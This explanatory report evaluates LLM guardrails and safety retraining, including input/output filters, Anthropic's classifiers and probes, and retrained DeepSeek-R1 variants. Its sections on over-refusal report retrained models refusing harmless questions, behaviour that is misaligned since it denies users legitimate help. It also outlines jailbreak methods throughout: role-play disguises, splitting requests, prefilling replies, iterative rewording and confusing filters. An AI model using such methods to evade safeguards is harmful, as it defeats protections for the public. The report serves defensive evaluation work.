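Platform 3 stopped two more attacks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were mathematics questions, which few institutions would want to block. All six that Platform 2 blocked were requests for code reviews. Its 0.6% rate of blocking harmless prompts would therefore be too low an estimate for a software company, whose users often ask for code reviews, and probably too high for a hospital.

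Most of the attacks that got past the input filters used role play, asking the model to speak as a character such as a detective or a security expert. Role play accounted for 10 of Platform 2's 11 misses and 7 of Platform 3's 9. It also accounted for 42 of the 51 Platform 1 misses that Unit 42 analysed, although the platform's total of 65 blocks implies 58 misses.

Among the attacks that the input filters missed, the output filters stopped two harmful answers on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. They had few harmful answers to catch because the model itself refused most of the attacks.

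Unit 42 then switched off the input filters and sent all 123 attacks to the model, which refused 109. Of the 14 harmful answers that remained, Platform 1's output filter missed five, Platform 2's missed one and the third platform's missed six. Fourteen answers are too few to rank the filters. The 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from about 35% to 87% for Platform 1 and from about 66% to nearly 100% for Platform 2.

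The model's refusals make a filter look better than it is. On Platform 1, the model and the output filter together stopped 118 of 123 attacks, or 96%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, although the filter stopped only nine of the 118. If the model refused nothing and the filter still caught 9 of every 14 harmful answers, about 44 of the 123 attacks would succeed. That number would be about 9 on Platform 2 and about 53 on Platform 3.

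Some open-weight models come close to that condition, as DeepSeek V4-Pro did under the attacks Struppek and colleagues tried. An intermediary that puts a filter around such a model can't rely on a figure measured with a model that refuses 109 of 123 attacks. It should give the output filter a set of answers already known to be harmful and count how many the filter catches. This is easy on Bedrock, because the customer can send text to the filter without running a model.

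### A million harmless requests and a hundred attacks

Unit 42's test used about eight harmless prompts for every attack, but attacks are much rarer in most institutions. If a service with Platform 2's input filter received 1,000,000 harmless requests and 100 malicious ones, then at the measured rates it would block about 6,000 harmless requests and 91 attacks, and let nine attacks through.

Only 1.5% of the blocked requests are attacks. A reviewer would see about 66 false alarms for each attack, and checking every blocked request at two minutes each would take about 200 hours. If no one reviews them, the service's operator doesn't learn who is attacking it, and 6,000 requests from users go unanswered.

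With the other two filters the totals would look like this:

- Platform 1 would block about 1,000 harmless requests and let 47 attacks through.
- Platform 3 would block about 131,000 harmless requests and let seven attacks through.

A service that would give out weapons instructions after a single successful attack might accept the second trade-off, but a hospital whose doctors need answers during a shift almost certainly would not.

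The 6,000 figure is a rough estimate. Six false positives in 1,000 prompts are consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 1.3%, or 2,000 to 13,000 blocked requests per million.

The estimate of nine attacks is probably too low, because the calculation allows for only one attempt per attacker. Someone whose prompt is blocked can reword it. If every rewording had an independent 9% chance of passing, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one role-play story may block the next, but attackers also learn from each refusal.

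### Ten filters that an institution can run itself

An institution that hosts its own model, as Saint-Luc does, can also download a filter and run it on its own server. In November 2025, Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten such filters from Meta, Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba, the research institute Allen AI and a community project. Young gave each filter 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, whose purpose was often disguised as business, research or a security audit.

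| Filter | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts blocked | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 91.8% | 78.0% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 88.0% | 77.1% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 97.3% | 21.8% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B (Meta) | 64.1% | 57.6% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
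| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 65.7% | 49.9% | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Qwen3Guard scored highest on the public prompts but 57 points lower on the new ones. Young's totals imply that it blocked about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones, so a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts does not explain the drop. Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts in training or only learned their blunt style, and Young could not establish which. Either way, public benchmark scores predict performance on new prompts no better for filters than for models.

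Young recommends judging filters mainly by how little their scores drop on new prompts, which favors the last two in the table. That recommendation seems mistaken. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were ones a filter should block, so a filter that blocked everything would score 93%. The two filters with the smallest drops each allowed fewer than two thirds of harmless prompts, while the other eight allowed at least 88%. A hospital that chose by the size of the drop would end up with a filter that blocks about a third of its doctors' harmless questions.

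Some of the new prompts are also not clearly harmful. In one example Young prints, the user asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which means talking staff into giving up access. In another, a supposed vendor asks how to get into a database. An attacker might send either, but so might a new employee or a real vendor. Young reports that the people who labelled the prompts agreed closely, which shows that they applied the same standard, but a hospital might still not want to block such questions. The 33.8% therefore probably understates how well Qwen3Guard would do against openly dangerous requests in unfamiliar words.

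Two filters sometimes answered like ordinary chatbots instead of giving a verdict. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses, and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did it in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained the material that the filter should have blocked, including scripts for deceiving people and complete disinformation articles. Users would not normally see them, because only the application reads the filter's output. But the application still has to handle the request when the filter returns neither "safe" nor "unsafe". If its programmers let such requests through, an attacker can bypass the filter by confusing it.

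How an institution sets up a filter can matter as much as which one it picks. This kind of filter needs written instructions along with the text it judges. When Young changed the wording of the instructions, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's changed by one point. The smaller versions of Google's and Meta's filters also beat the larger ones, so size did not predict quality.

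### Amazon's and Microsoft's filters in 2026

Li, Li and colleagues, whose description of Azure appears above, published a test of named cloud products in April 2026. They work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, which sells DKnownAI Guard, the competing filter that came first on both measures.

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught, of 852 | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked, of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 87.2% | 10.2% |
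| Azure Content Safety | 83.9% | 14.5% |
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 12.7% |
| DKnownAI Guard | 96.5% | 9.6% |

The company drew 1,018 prompts from eight public collections whose makers had labelled every prompt harmful. Its reviewers then judged that 166 of them posed no real threat, so the company whose product won the comparison also decided which answers were right. Its product allowed 150 harmless prompts, and AWS's allowed 149.

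The products did not run at comparable thresholds either. The company counted any Azure severity score above zero as a block, the strictest possible threshold, but counted a block by Lakera's filter only when it reported high confidence. Some of Azure's 14.5% may come from that choice. Because the harmless prompts all came from collections of harmful ones, the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. They are more relevant to a security team or a poison centre, whose everyday questions resemble attacks.

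The figures for attacks caught are still useful as a rough check on vendors' claims. Both cloud filters caught most of the 852 harmful prompts, but neither came close to catching them all. AWS missed 109 and Azure missed 137, although all the prompts came from public sources.

AWS advertises on its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* product page that its content filters help block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. That figure is a maximum, and the page does not give a false positive rate or describe the test behind it. A customer therefore cannot use the figure to estimate how many attacks will get through.

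A hospital could run its own test, but AWS's rules don't make clear which kinds of testing are allowed. The Service Terms let customers benchmark its services, but anyone who publishes the results must include enough detail for others to repeat the work. The Responsible AI Policy forbids customers to intentionally circumvent safety filters, with no exception for testing. Sending a fixed list of prompts looks like benchmarking, but rewording a blocked prompt until it passes looks like circumvention, so a hospital planning to reword prompts would be wise to get written permission first. Young left commercial filters out of the ten-filter test because their terms restrict adversarial testing.

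## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers as a standard for filters under attack

Few vendors publish what happens when skilled people attack their filters for weeks. Anthropic has done so for its constitutional classifiers, which guard its closed Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It keeps some design details secret, but its papers show roughly what a well-funded filter can do.

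### Written rules and synthetic examples

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules on chemical weapons allow it to explain high-school chemistry or list common medications, but not to help someone purify restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic turns the rules into a filter:

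1. A model without refusal training writes questions that cover every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks.
3. Anthropic adds a large stock of harmless text, so that the filter also learns what ordinary requests look like.
4. It trains two classifiers on the result, one to read prompts and one to read answers.

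After each word fragment the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate crosses a threshold. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training examples without waiting for real attacks.

### What the first attackers achieved

Anthropic invited 405 testers, of whom about 183 were active, to try to break a prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant one method that got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions in the test. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Universal jailbreaks matter most because making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur needs reliable help with nearly all of them.

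The testers knew how the system was built, and most could revise a failed submission after learning which answers had passed. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, and none of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. A programming error had let the system send up to 128 more word fragments after the output classifier flagged an answer. An intermediary could make the same mistake with any filter it buys, which is a good reason to test the finished system against attacks as well as the filter.

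Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers on a larger set of harmless examples and limited them to chemical weapons. In automated tests, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and raised computing costs by 23.7%. Covering more topics led to more refusals. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

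In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week attacking a demo of its classifiers that was set up to block questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants later did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier to break than a real service in two respects: participants could have the model's answers graded immediately, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

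### Reading the whole exchange

Further testing exposed a weakness in judging prompts and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. These tricks also made the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%.

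Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. On its own, the exchange classifier used 50% more computing than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they added a first check that reads the model's internal activity and needs much less computing.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

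*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring word fragments so that one odd word does not trigger it. It adds very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

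In the final design, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to an exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores, with nearly equal weights, to decide whether to block. Anthropic ran this system alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month to measure refusals.

| Version | Attack testing | Most successful jailbreak | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing |
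|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 4,720 hours | None answered all ten questions | About 44% | High |
| Revised version, 2025 | About 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak, eight of eight questions | 0.38 points more than without it | 23.7% |
| Probe and exchange classifier, 2026 | About 1,736 hours | Six or seven of eight questions | 0.05% | About 1% |

The 2026 filter would block about 500 of a million ordinary requests (0.05%), compared with about 6,000 for the best-balanced of the three cloud filters that Unit 42 tested. However, the cloud filters covered many more kinds of harm, and Unit 42 used different prompts.

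Most of the 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic advertises came before the new design. Anthropic measures the drop from the original system's refusal rate of 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues also measured a later system, with separate input and output classifiers, whose rate was already down to 0.073%.

The evidence that the new design is harder to break is also weaker than it looks, and much weaker than the evidence that it uses less computing power. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the separate classifiers. If the two systems were equally robust and the attempts independent, testers would still have found no more than one serious jailbreak about 12% of the time.

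### Attacks after the bounty programmes

Expert attackers have done better than the bounty hunters. Cunningham and colleagues note that specialists outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. That version used two exchange classifiers and no probe.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. It also defeated OpenAI's filter, and both companies have since added countermeasures.

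UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a filter that checks each exchange separately cannot detect repeated probing. The attack on Anthropic's system took about 660,000 queries, and on ordinary accounts, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban.

The institute's success does not contradict FAR.AI's later failure to find a reusable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic also guards with classifiers. FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker who uses its toolkit, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that an experienced attacker would probably find many more ways past the safeguards.

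### From 0% to 71% on the same filters

An intermediary could build a simpler system from free parts, as McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) did in *STACK* at FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute. They protected Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with an input filter and an output filter, each smaller than the model. Their best filter was Google's Gemma 2, a general-purpose model with 9 billion weights, which they gave written instructions and a few examples but no further training. It did better overall than ShieldGemma, which Google had trained from the same model to be a filter.

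The system was tested against three published attack methods, which reword a request many times and succeed if any version works. On ClearHarm, a collection of requests that have no innocent use, the attack success rate was 0%.

McKenzie and colleagues then used a staged attack designed for layered filters, and it succeeded on 71% of the same requests.

A hospital that had run only the first test could have truthfully reported that no attack succeeded. A fixed test shows how a filter handles people who copy known attacks, which is useful because many attackers do this. But it doesn't show the most that someone who studies the filter can achieve. For those attackers, a more useful measure is the time or money they need to find a jailbreak that keeps working, which is why Anthropic reports hours and FAR.AI reports dollars. These figures still depend on who was trying, and McKenzie and colleagues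 argue that a time-limited exercise with human testers can severely overestimate a system's security.

McKenzie and colleagues also set the free system's thresholds so that it refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most uses.

### When two filters miss the same attacks

Suppose 1,000 attacks reach a pair of filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks, and either filter can block a request. The first lets 100 through. If the second filter's failures are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so the pair misses 1% of all attacks. If it fails on exactly the same inputs, all 100 get through and the pair misses 10%, no better than one filter alone. The general rule is:

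P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

A vendor who multiplies 10% by 10% to get a joint miss rate of 1% assumes that the second filter misses only 10% of the attacks the first one missed. If the two filters' failures have a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

Independent failure is a poor assumption for two filters trained on the same public collections of jailbreaks, since both may miss attacks that those collections lack. The assumption is even worse against adaptive attackers, who look for inputs that pass both filters.

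Published results vary widely. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 4 on jailbreaks that had worked on an older Chinese model, ChatGLM3-6B. Llama Guard missed 40.8% of them as an input filter and caught only 13.7% of those as an output filter, so 35.2% got through both. If the output filter had also missed 40.8%, independently of the input filter, only 16.6% would have got through. The output filter may share the input filter's blind spots or may simply be weaker, and these figures don't show which.

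Anthropic's second layer, the output classifier, did much more, stopping about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. On a sample of prompts from the first bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues found that the input classifier reduced the attack success rate from about 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less often about which jailbreaks looked harmful than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. An intermediary choosing a second filter would therefore probably gain more from one that examines something different, such as the model's activations, than from another product that reads the same text.

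Layers also accumulate false positives. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests and either can block, together they block between 1% and 2%. Anthropic avoids most of this increase by having its probe escalate requests to a second check instead of refusing them. But an attack the probe misses never reaches the second check, so the probe has to flag almost anything suspicious.

### Learning from unfamiliar attacks

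Researchers have tried to make filters better at catching new attacks. GuardrailAgent, which Chang and colleagues built, compares each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks. When the input check misses an attack but the output check catches it, the system adds the prompt to the library. Starting with an empty library, it raised its detection rate from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. It learned fastest when attackers reused a template and did much worse against two methods that vary the wording each time.

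This kind of learning depends on the output check, which in the full system caught only 15.9% of the successful jailbreaks that the input check had missed. If that rate held for a new attack, an average of about five harmful answers would get through before the system recorded its first example. The two checks together took about ten seconds per request and sent the text to an OpenAI model. A hospital that runs its own model to keep patient records on site could hardly accept sending that text to OpenAI, though it could try using a local model for the checks.

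In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) took a different approach with ARBITER, a filter that writes the best case that a prompt is harmless and the best case that it is harmful, then decides between them. This suits prompts such as a doctor's question about a fatal dose. They trained ARBITER on one public collection of prompts at a time and tested it on others, using the F1 score, which is high only if a filter catches most harmful prompts and most of the prompts it flags are harmful. A version trained on WildGuardMix scored 89 out of 100 on that collection's test prompts, 82 on a second collection and 68 on a third, ToxicChat.

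ARBITER usually beat rival filters trained on the same data when tested on unfamiliar prompts. Part of its drop in performance may come from differences in how the prompt collections define harm. A hospital would face the same problem, because its own definition of a harmful request won't exactly match any of theirs.

### What a host could copy

Hosts of open-weight models can monitor a model's internal activity, which most buyers of closed models cannot do. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this requires full access to the model, and that defenders without it see only inputs and outputs. Saint-Luc could train a probe to monitor Qwen3-235B on its own server, but a hospital that rents DeepSeek's model from AWS would need AWS to do it.

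The probe takes little compute to run but is harder to train well. Anthropic trained its probe on labels from a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4 and checked it on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which would be a nuisance in a hospital or university. Because a probe uses one model's activations, a host would also have to test it again, and probably retrain it, whenever the weights changed.

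Intermediaries would have more trouble finding specialists than paying people to attack their filters. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty programme and $55,000 to the winners of the public demo, sums that a cloud company could easily afford. Specialists have to decide which chemistry questions are dangerous, judge whether a jailbroken answer would really help someone do harm, and turn each new attack into training examples. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment.

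The results depend more on this work than on having the most capable model, which is somewhat encouraging for intermediaries. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes that point. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request.

A host also needs people who can respond when a filter fails. According to the security company F5, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 over a reported jailbreak. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also flagged some legitimate coding requests. Most hospitals could not produce such a fix themselves and would depend on their supplier.

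Hospitals can watch for repeated attempts more easily than operators of public chatbots can. Hospital users log in under their own names, so one account that sets off the filter 50 times in an evening is easy to spot and suspend. The operator of a public chatbot has to find such accounts among those of millions of strangers, who can open new ones.

A buyer could also ask whether a supplier's system meets FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) bases this standard on a representative sample of jailbreaks and says that meeting it does not guarantee security.

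Even a filter as good as Anthropic's would cover only some of an institution's concerns. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* reports that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Anthropic says Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or other hacking. It says separate classifiers handle some of the topics outside their scope, and it does not consider others harmful. The cybersecurity classifiers also have a deliberate "safety margin" that blocks many harmless requests close to prohibited ones.

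An intermediary could write rules for other subjects, such as medical disinformation, and train a filter on them in the same way, but the filter would still let through a wrong dose that looked plausible.

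## DeepSeek-R1 retrained for safety by other companies

An intermediary that does not want to rely only on a filter can retrain the model. DeepSeek-R1 is a useful case for judging what retraining achieves, because at least six groups retrained it and published some of their results. The groups disagreed about what a safer R1 would do.

### Huawei and Perplexity wanted opposite things

Chinese regulators require AI models to reflect the country's "socialist values" before public release. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 with such rules in mind, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Safe. According to The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*, a Reuters report, Huawei listed politically sensitive content among "common harmful issues", along with toxic speech and incitement to illegal activities.

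The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 for the opposite purpose, and says in its model card, *R1 1776*, that it removed Chinese Communist Party censorship from the model. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the commercial reason that a model is less helpful in finance if it avoids questions about an invasion of Taiwan. Huawei could therefore count a frank answer about Taiwan as a failure, and Perplexity could count it as a success.

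Microsoft trained its version, MAI-DS-R1, to answer more of the censored questions and fewer of the harmful ones. Researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom used a Chinese definition of safety. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes how they retrained the full R1 and all six distilled versions, then tested them on a benchmark whose categories range from sexism to "inciting separatism".

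Two research groups had the narrower goal of making R1's distilled versions refuse plainly harmful requests without getting worse at reasoning. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 15,000 training examples, and *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used only 1,000.

| Version | Aim | Training examples | Models retrained | Reported effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe | Follow Chinese content rules | Chinese and English safety data | Full R1 | Less than 1% worse |
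| R1 1776 | Answer questions censored in China | Based on about 40,000 prompts | Full R1 | On par with R1 |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Answer censored questions, refuse harmful ones | 110,000 on safety, about 350,000 on topics with reported biases | Full R1 | About equal, better at some coding |
| China Unicom's versions | Meet a Chinese safety benchmark | About 50,000 | Full R1 and six distilled | 4.1 points worse to 5.0 better, depending on model and test |
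| RealSafe-R1 | Refuse harmful requests | 15,000 | Five distilled | On average 2.0 points worse to 1.2 better, leaving out a truthfulness test |
| STAR-1 | Refuse harmful requests | 1,000 | Five distilled | On average 3.0 points worse to 1.3 better |

The effects on ability are small, but nearly all the figures come from the companies that did the retraining. Microsoft, a rival, tested R1 1776 on school mathematics and found a loss that its maker had not reported. In English the model scored 96.8%, compared with 97.2% for the original R1, but in Chinese it scored 79.6%, compared with 88.0%.

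Most of the tests are also exam questions in mathematics, science and programming. Such questions rarely sound dangerous, so they would hardly reveal a new tendency to refuse.

### One training example, step by step

All six groups used supervised fine-tuning, in which the trainer supplies prompts and the desired answers, and software adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely.

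Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a request for help writing a deceptive email to steal someone's banking details. A distilled R1 model reasoned about how the email should start and how vague it could be, then wrote it. To produce a better response, the researchers gave the question to the full R1 along with a written policy on privacy. R1 reasoned that the user was trying to deceive someone, that the policy required a refusal, and that its reply should be clear. It wrote, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request."

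Another model, GPT-4o, graded about 41,000 such responses on their safety, their use of the policy and their logic. Wang and colleagues kept the 2,368 that got full marks and cut them to 1,000 with a balanced mix of subjects. Each training example includes the question, the reasoning and the refusal but not the policy, so the model has to learn to refuse without being given the rules.

During training, software measures how improbable the model finds the desired response. This quantity is called the loss:

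*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the word fragment (token) at position *t* in the desired response, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to that token given the text before it.

Suppose the model gives the first three fragments of the refusal, "I'm", "sorry" and "but", probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.80. Their negative natural logarithms add 3.00 + 0.11 + 0.22 = 3.33 to the loss. The software calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the total loss, then adjusts the weights slightly. If further training raises the probabilities to 0.60, 0.95 and 0.90, the three fragments add only 0.67.

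In this made-up case, 90% of the original loss comes from "I'm", because once the model has started an apology, the rest is likely to follow. That may help explain why attackers like to write the start of a model's reply, where it would have begun to refuse, as in the attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro. In a real example, the loss is also summed over the reasoning, which is much longer than the refusal, so the training changes how the model thinks about a request as well as how it replies.

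The retraining procedure is not specific to preventing harm, so Perplexity could also use it to make R1 more willing to discuss topics that China censors. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, human experts listed about 300 of these topics. Perplexity then built a classifier to find prompts on them and trained R1 on questions paired with suitable answers.

Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, a project description in Chinese, says they based their training examples on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". After supervised training, they added a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours the ones that score well.

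The computing power needed for retraining depends mostly on the size of the model. Wang and colleagues retrained a model with 8 billion weights in 45 minutes on eight graphics cards, which a hospital's IT department could manage. Huawei used 1,000 of its own AI chips to retrain the full R1, and running the retrained model takes at least eight Huawei servers.

### Why disguised requests still get through

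Huawei said DeepSeek-R1-Safe was nearly 100% successful against common threats. Jackson (2025) counts 14 kinds of these threats in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*. Success fell to about 40% when testers hid the same threats in role play, invented scenarios or code.

Huawei also gave an overall score of 83%. If that is a simple average over all test prompts, about 72% of those prompts were undisguised. With equal numbers of disguised and undisguised prompts, the same model would have scored 70%, so a buyer should ask for the two scores separately.

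The overall score was 8% to 15% better than those of models such as the original R1, which implies R1 already scored around 70% or 75%. Other testers found R1 far less safe. Microsoft got harmful answers from it to 44% of its test requests. Zhang, Lei and colleagues cite a study by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania in which all 50 harmful prompts succeeded. The attacks and grading presumably differed, so one maker's percentage is weak evidence of how its model would do on another's test.

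The rate probably fell from 100% to 40% because retraining teaches a model when to refuse but leaves its knowledge mostly intact. Training rewards the model for answering a request for a phishing email with an apology, but it doesn't remove the model's knowledge of how such emails work. If a new request is disguised well enough that it doesn't trigger a refusal, the model can still use that knowledge to answer it.

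R1's behaviour before retraining fits this account. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues noticed that R1 often generated a warning about a danger and then complied anyway. When asked how to hold a large event without the police finding out, it raised the possibility that this was illegal, then recommended encrypted messaging and avoiding public promotion. Retraining could work with so few examples because it only had to teach R1 to follow such warnings with a refusal.

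*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that further training easily removes R1's refusals while preserving the quality of its answers.

If the account is right, a retrained model should do best on requests that look like its training examples. The largest RealSafe-R1 model, with 32 billion weights, mostly behaves this way:

| Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
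|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, harm score | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Requests reworded to persuade, harm score | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Requests that another model kept rewording, harm score | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Harmful prompts from real users, share fully answered | 49.8% | 31.8% |

The harm score measures how fully an answer complies with the request, on a scale from 0 to 1. Although the training data included 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, the model still did worst against the attack that revises its wording when earlier attempts fail.

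The last row may matter more to an institution because its prompts come from real conversations with a chatbot. A model that scored a perfect 0.00 on a standard benchmark answered almost a third of them in full. Some of these prompts may be less clearly harmful than the benchmark's requests, but they are closer to what ordinary users write.

STAR-1 provides the best evidence against the simplest version of the account, that the model learns only to recognise familiar wording. Wang and colleagues tested their models on WildJailbreak, a collection of 250 disguised requests that they describe as unlike the training examples. The share of safe responses from the 32-billion-weight model rose from 58.4% to 93.6%, more than we should expect if that version were true.

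An experiment with a smaller model suggests that the reasoning in the examples made the difference. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a model with 7 billion weights on the complete examples and another on the same examples without the reasoning.

| Safe responses, 7-billion-weight model | Before retraining | Trained on refusals alone | Trained on reasoning and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.1% | 88.8% | 99.0% |
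| Disguised requests | 50.0% | 66.4% | 87.6% |

Training on refusals alone taught the model to decline most openly harmful requests but helped much less with disguised ones. A model trained to work out what a user wants seems better at recognising harmful requests that are disguised in new ways.

However, when Wang and colleagues retrained an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, which answers without reasoning first, refusals alone worked better on the disguised requests (94.8% against 88.8%). An intermediary should therefore use examples that match how its model normally responds.

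The STAR-1 results probably make the models look somewhat safer than they are. WildJailbreak is a fixed list of attacks, so nobody adapted them to the retrained models. Wang and colleagues also used Meta's Llama Guard to judge whether responses were safe. One version of that filter missed most of the harmful prompts in Young's test, although judging prompts is a different task from judging responses.

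The choice of judge and prompts affects how safe a model appears. Before retraining the same 32-billion-weight model, both research groups tested it with harmful prompts from the same collection of real conversations. Wang and colleagues rated 80% of its responses safe, while Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found that it fully answered half the prompts they had selected.

### Harmless questions that the models now refuse

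A model that has learned to react to alarming words will probably also refuse harmless requests that contain them. RealSafe-R1 refused the question "How do I best execute a risky plan?", which the model had answered before retraining.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous. The figures include only full refusals.

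| Weights in the model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5%, 85.5% | 18.0%, 72.0% |
| 7 billion | 35.5%, 98.0% | 8.4%, 88.8% |
| 8 billion | 24.5%, 87.0% | 6.8%, 35.6% |
| 14 billion | 24.5%, 87.0% | 4.8%, 23.6% |
| 32 billion | 26.5%, 81.0% | 4.8%, 18.8% |

Retraining made the 7-billion-weight model worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though it refused a larger share of harmful prompts than the other four models. The gap between its refusal rates for the two kinds shrank from 27 percentage points to 9, so it had mostly learned to refuse anything that sounded alarming. The 32-billion-weight model got better at telling them apart, and its gap grew from 22 points to 62, though it also refused about four times as many harmless prompts as before.

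This is unsurprising because all 15,000 training examples ended in a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have fitted them very well. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the lack of harmless examples caused the problem.

Wang and colleagues tried to fix the same fault in STAR-1 by adding as many as 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, each with a helpful answer. In the two models they tested, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models did not refuse rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, which left about one in five still refused. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, the same trade-off that a filter's threshold creates.

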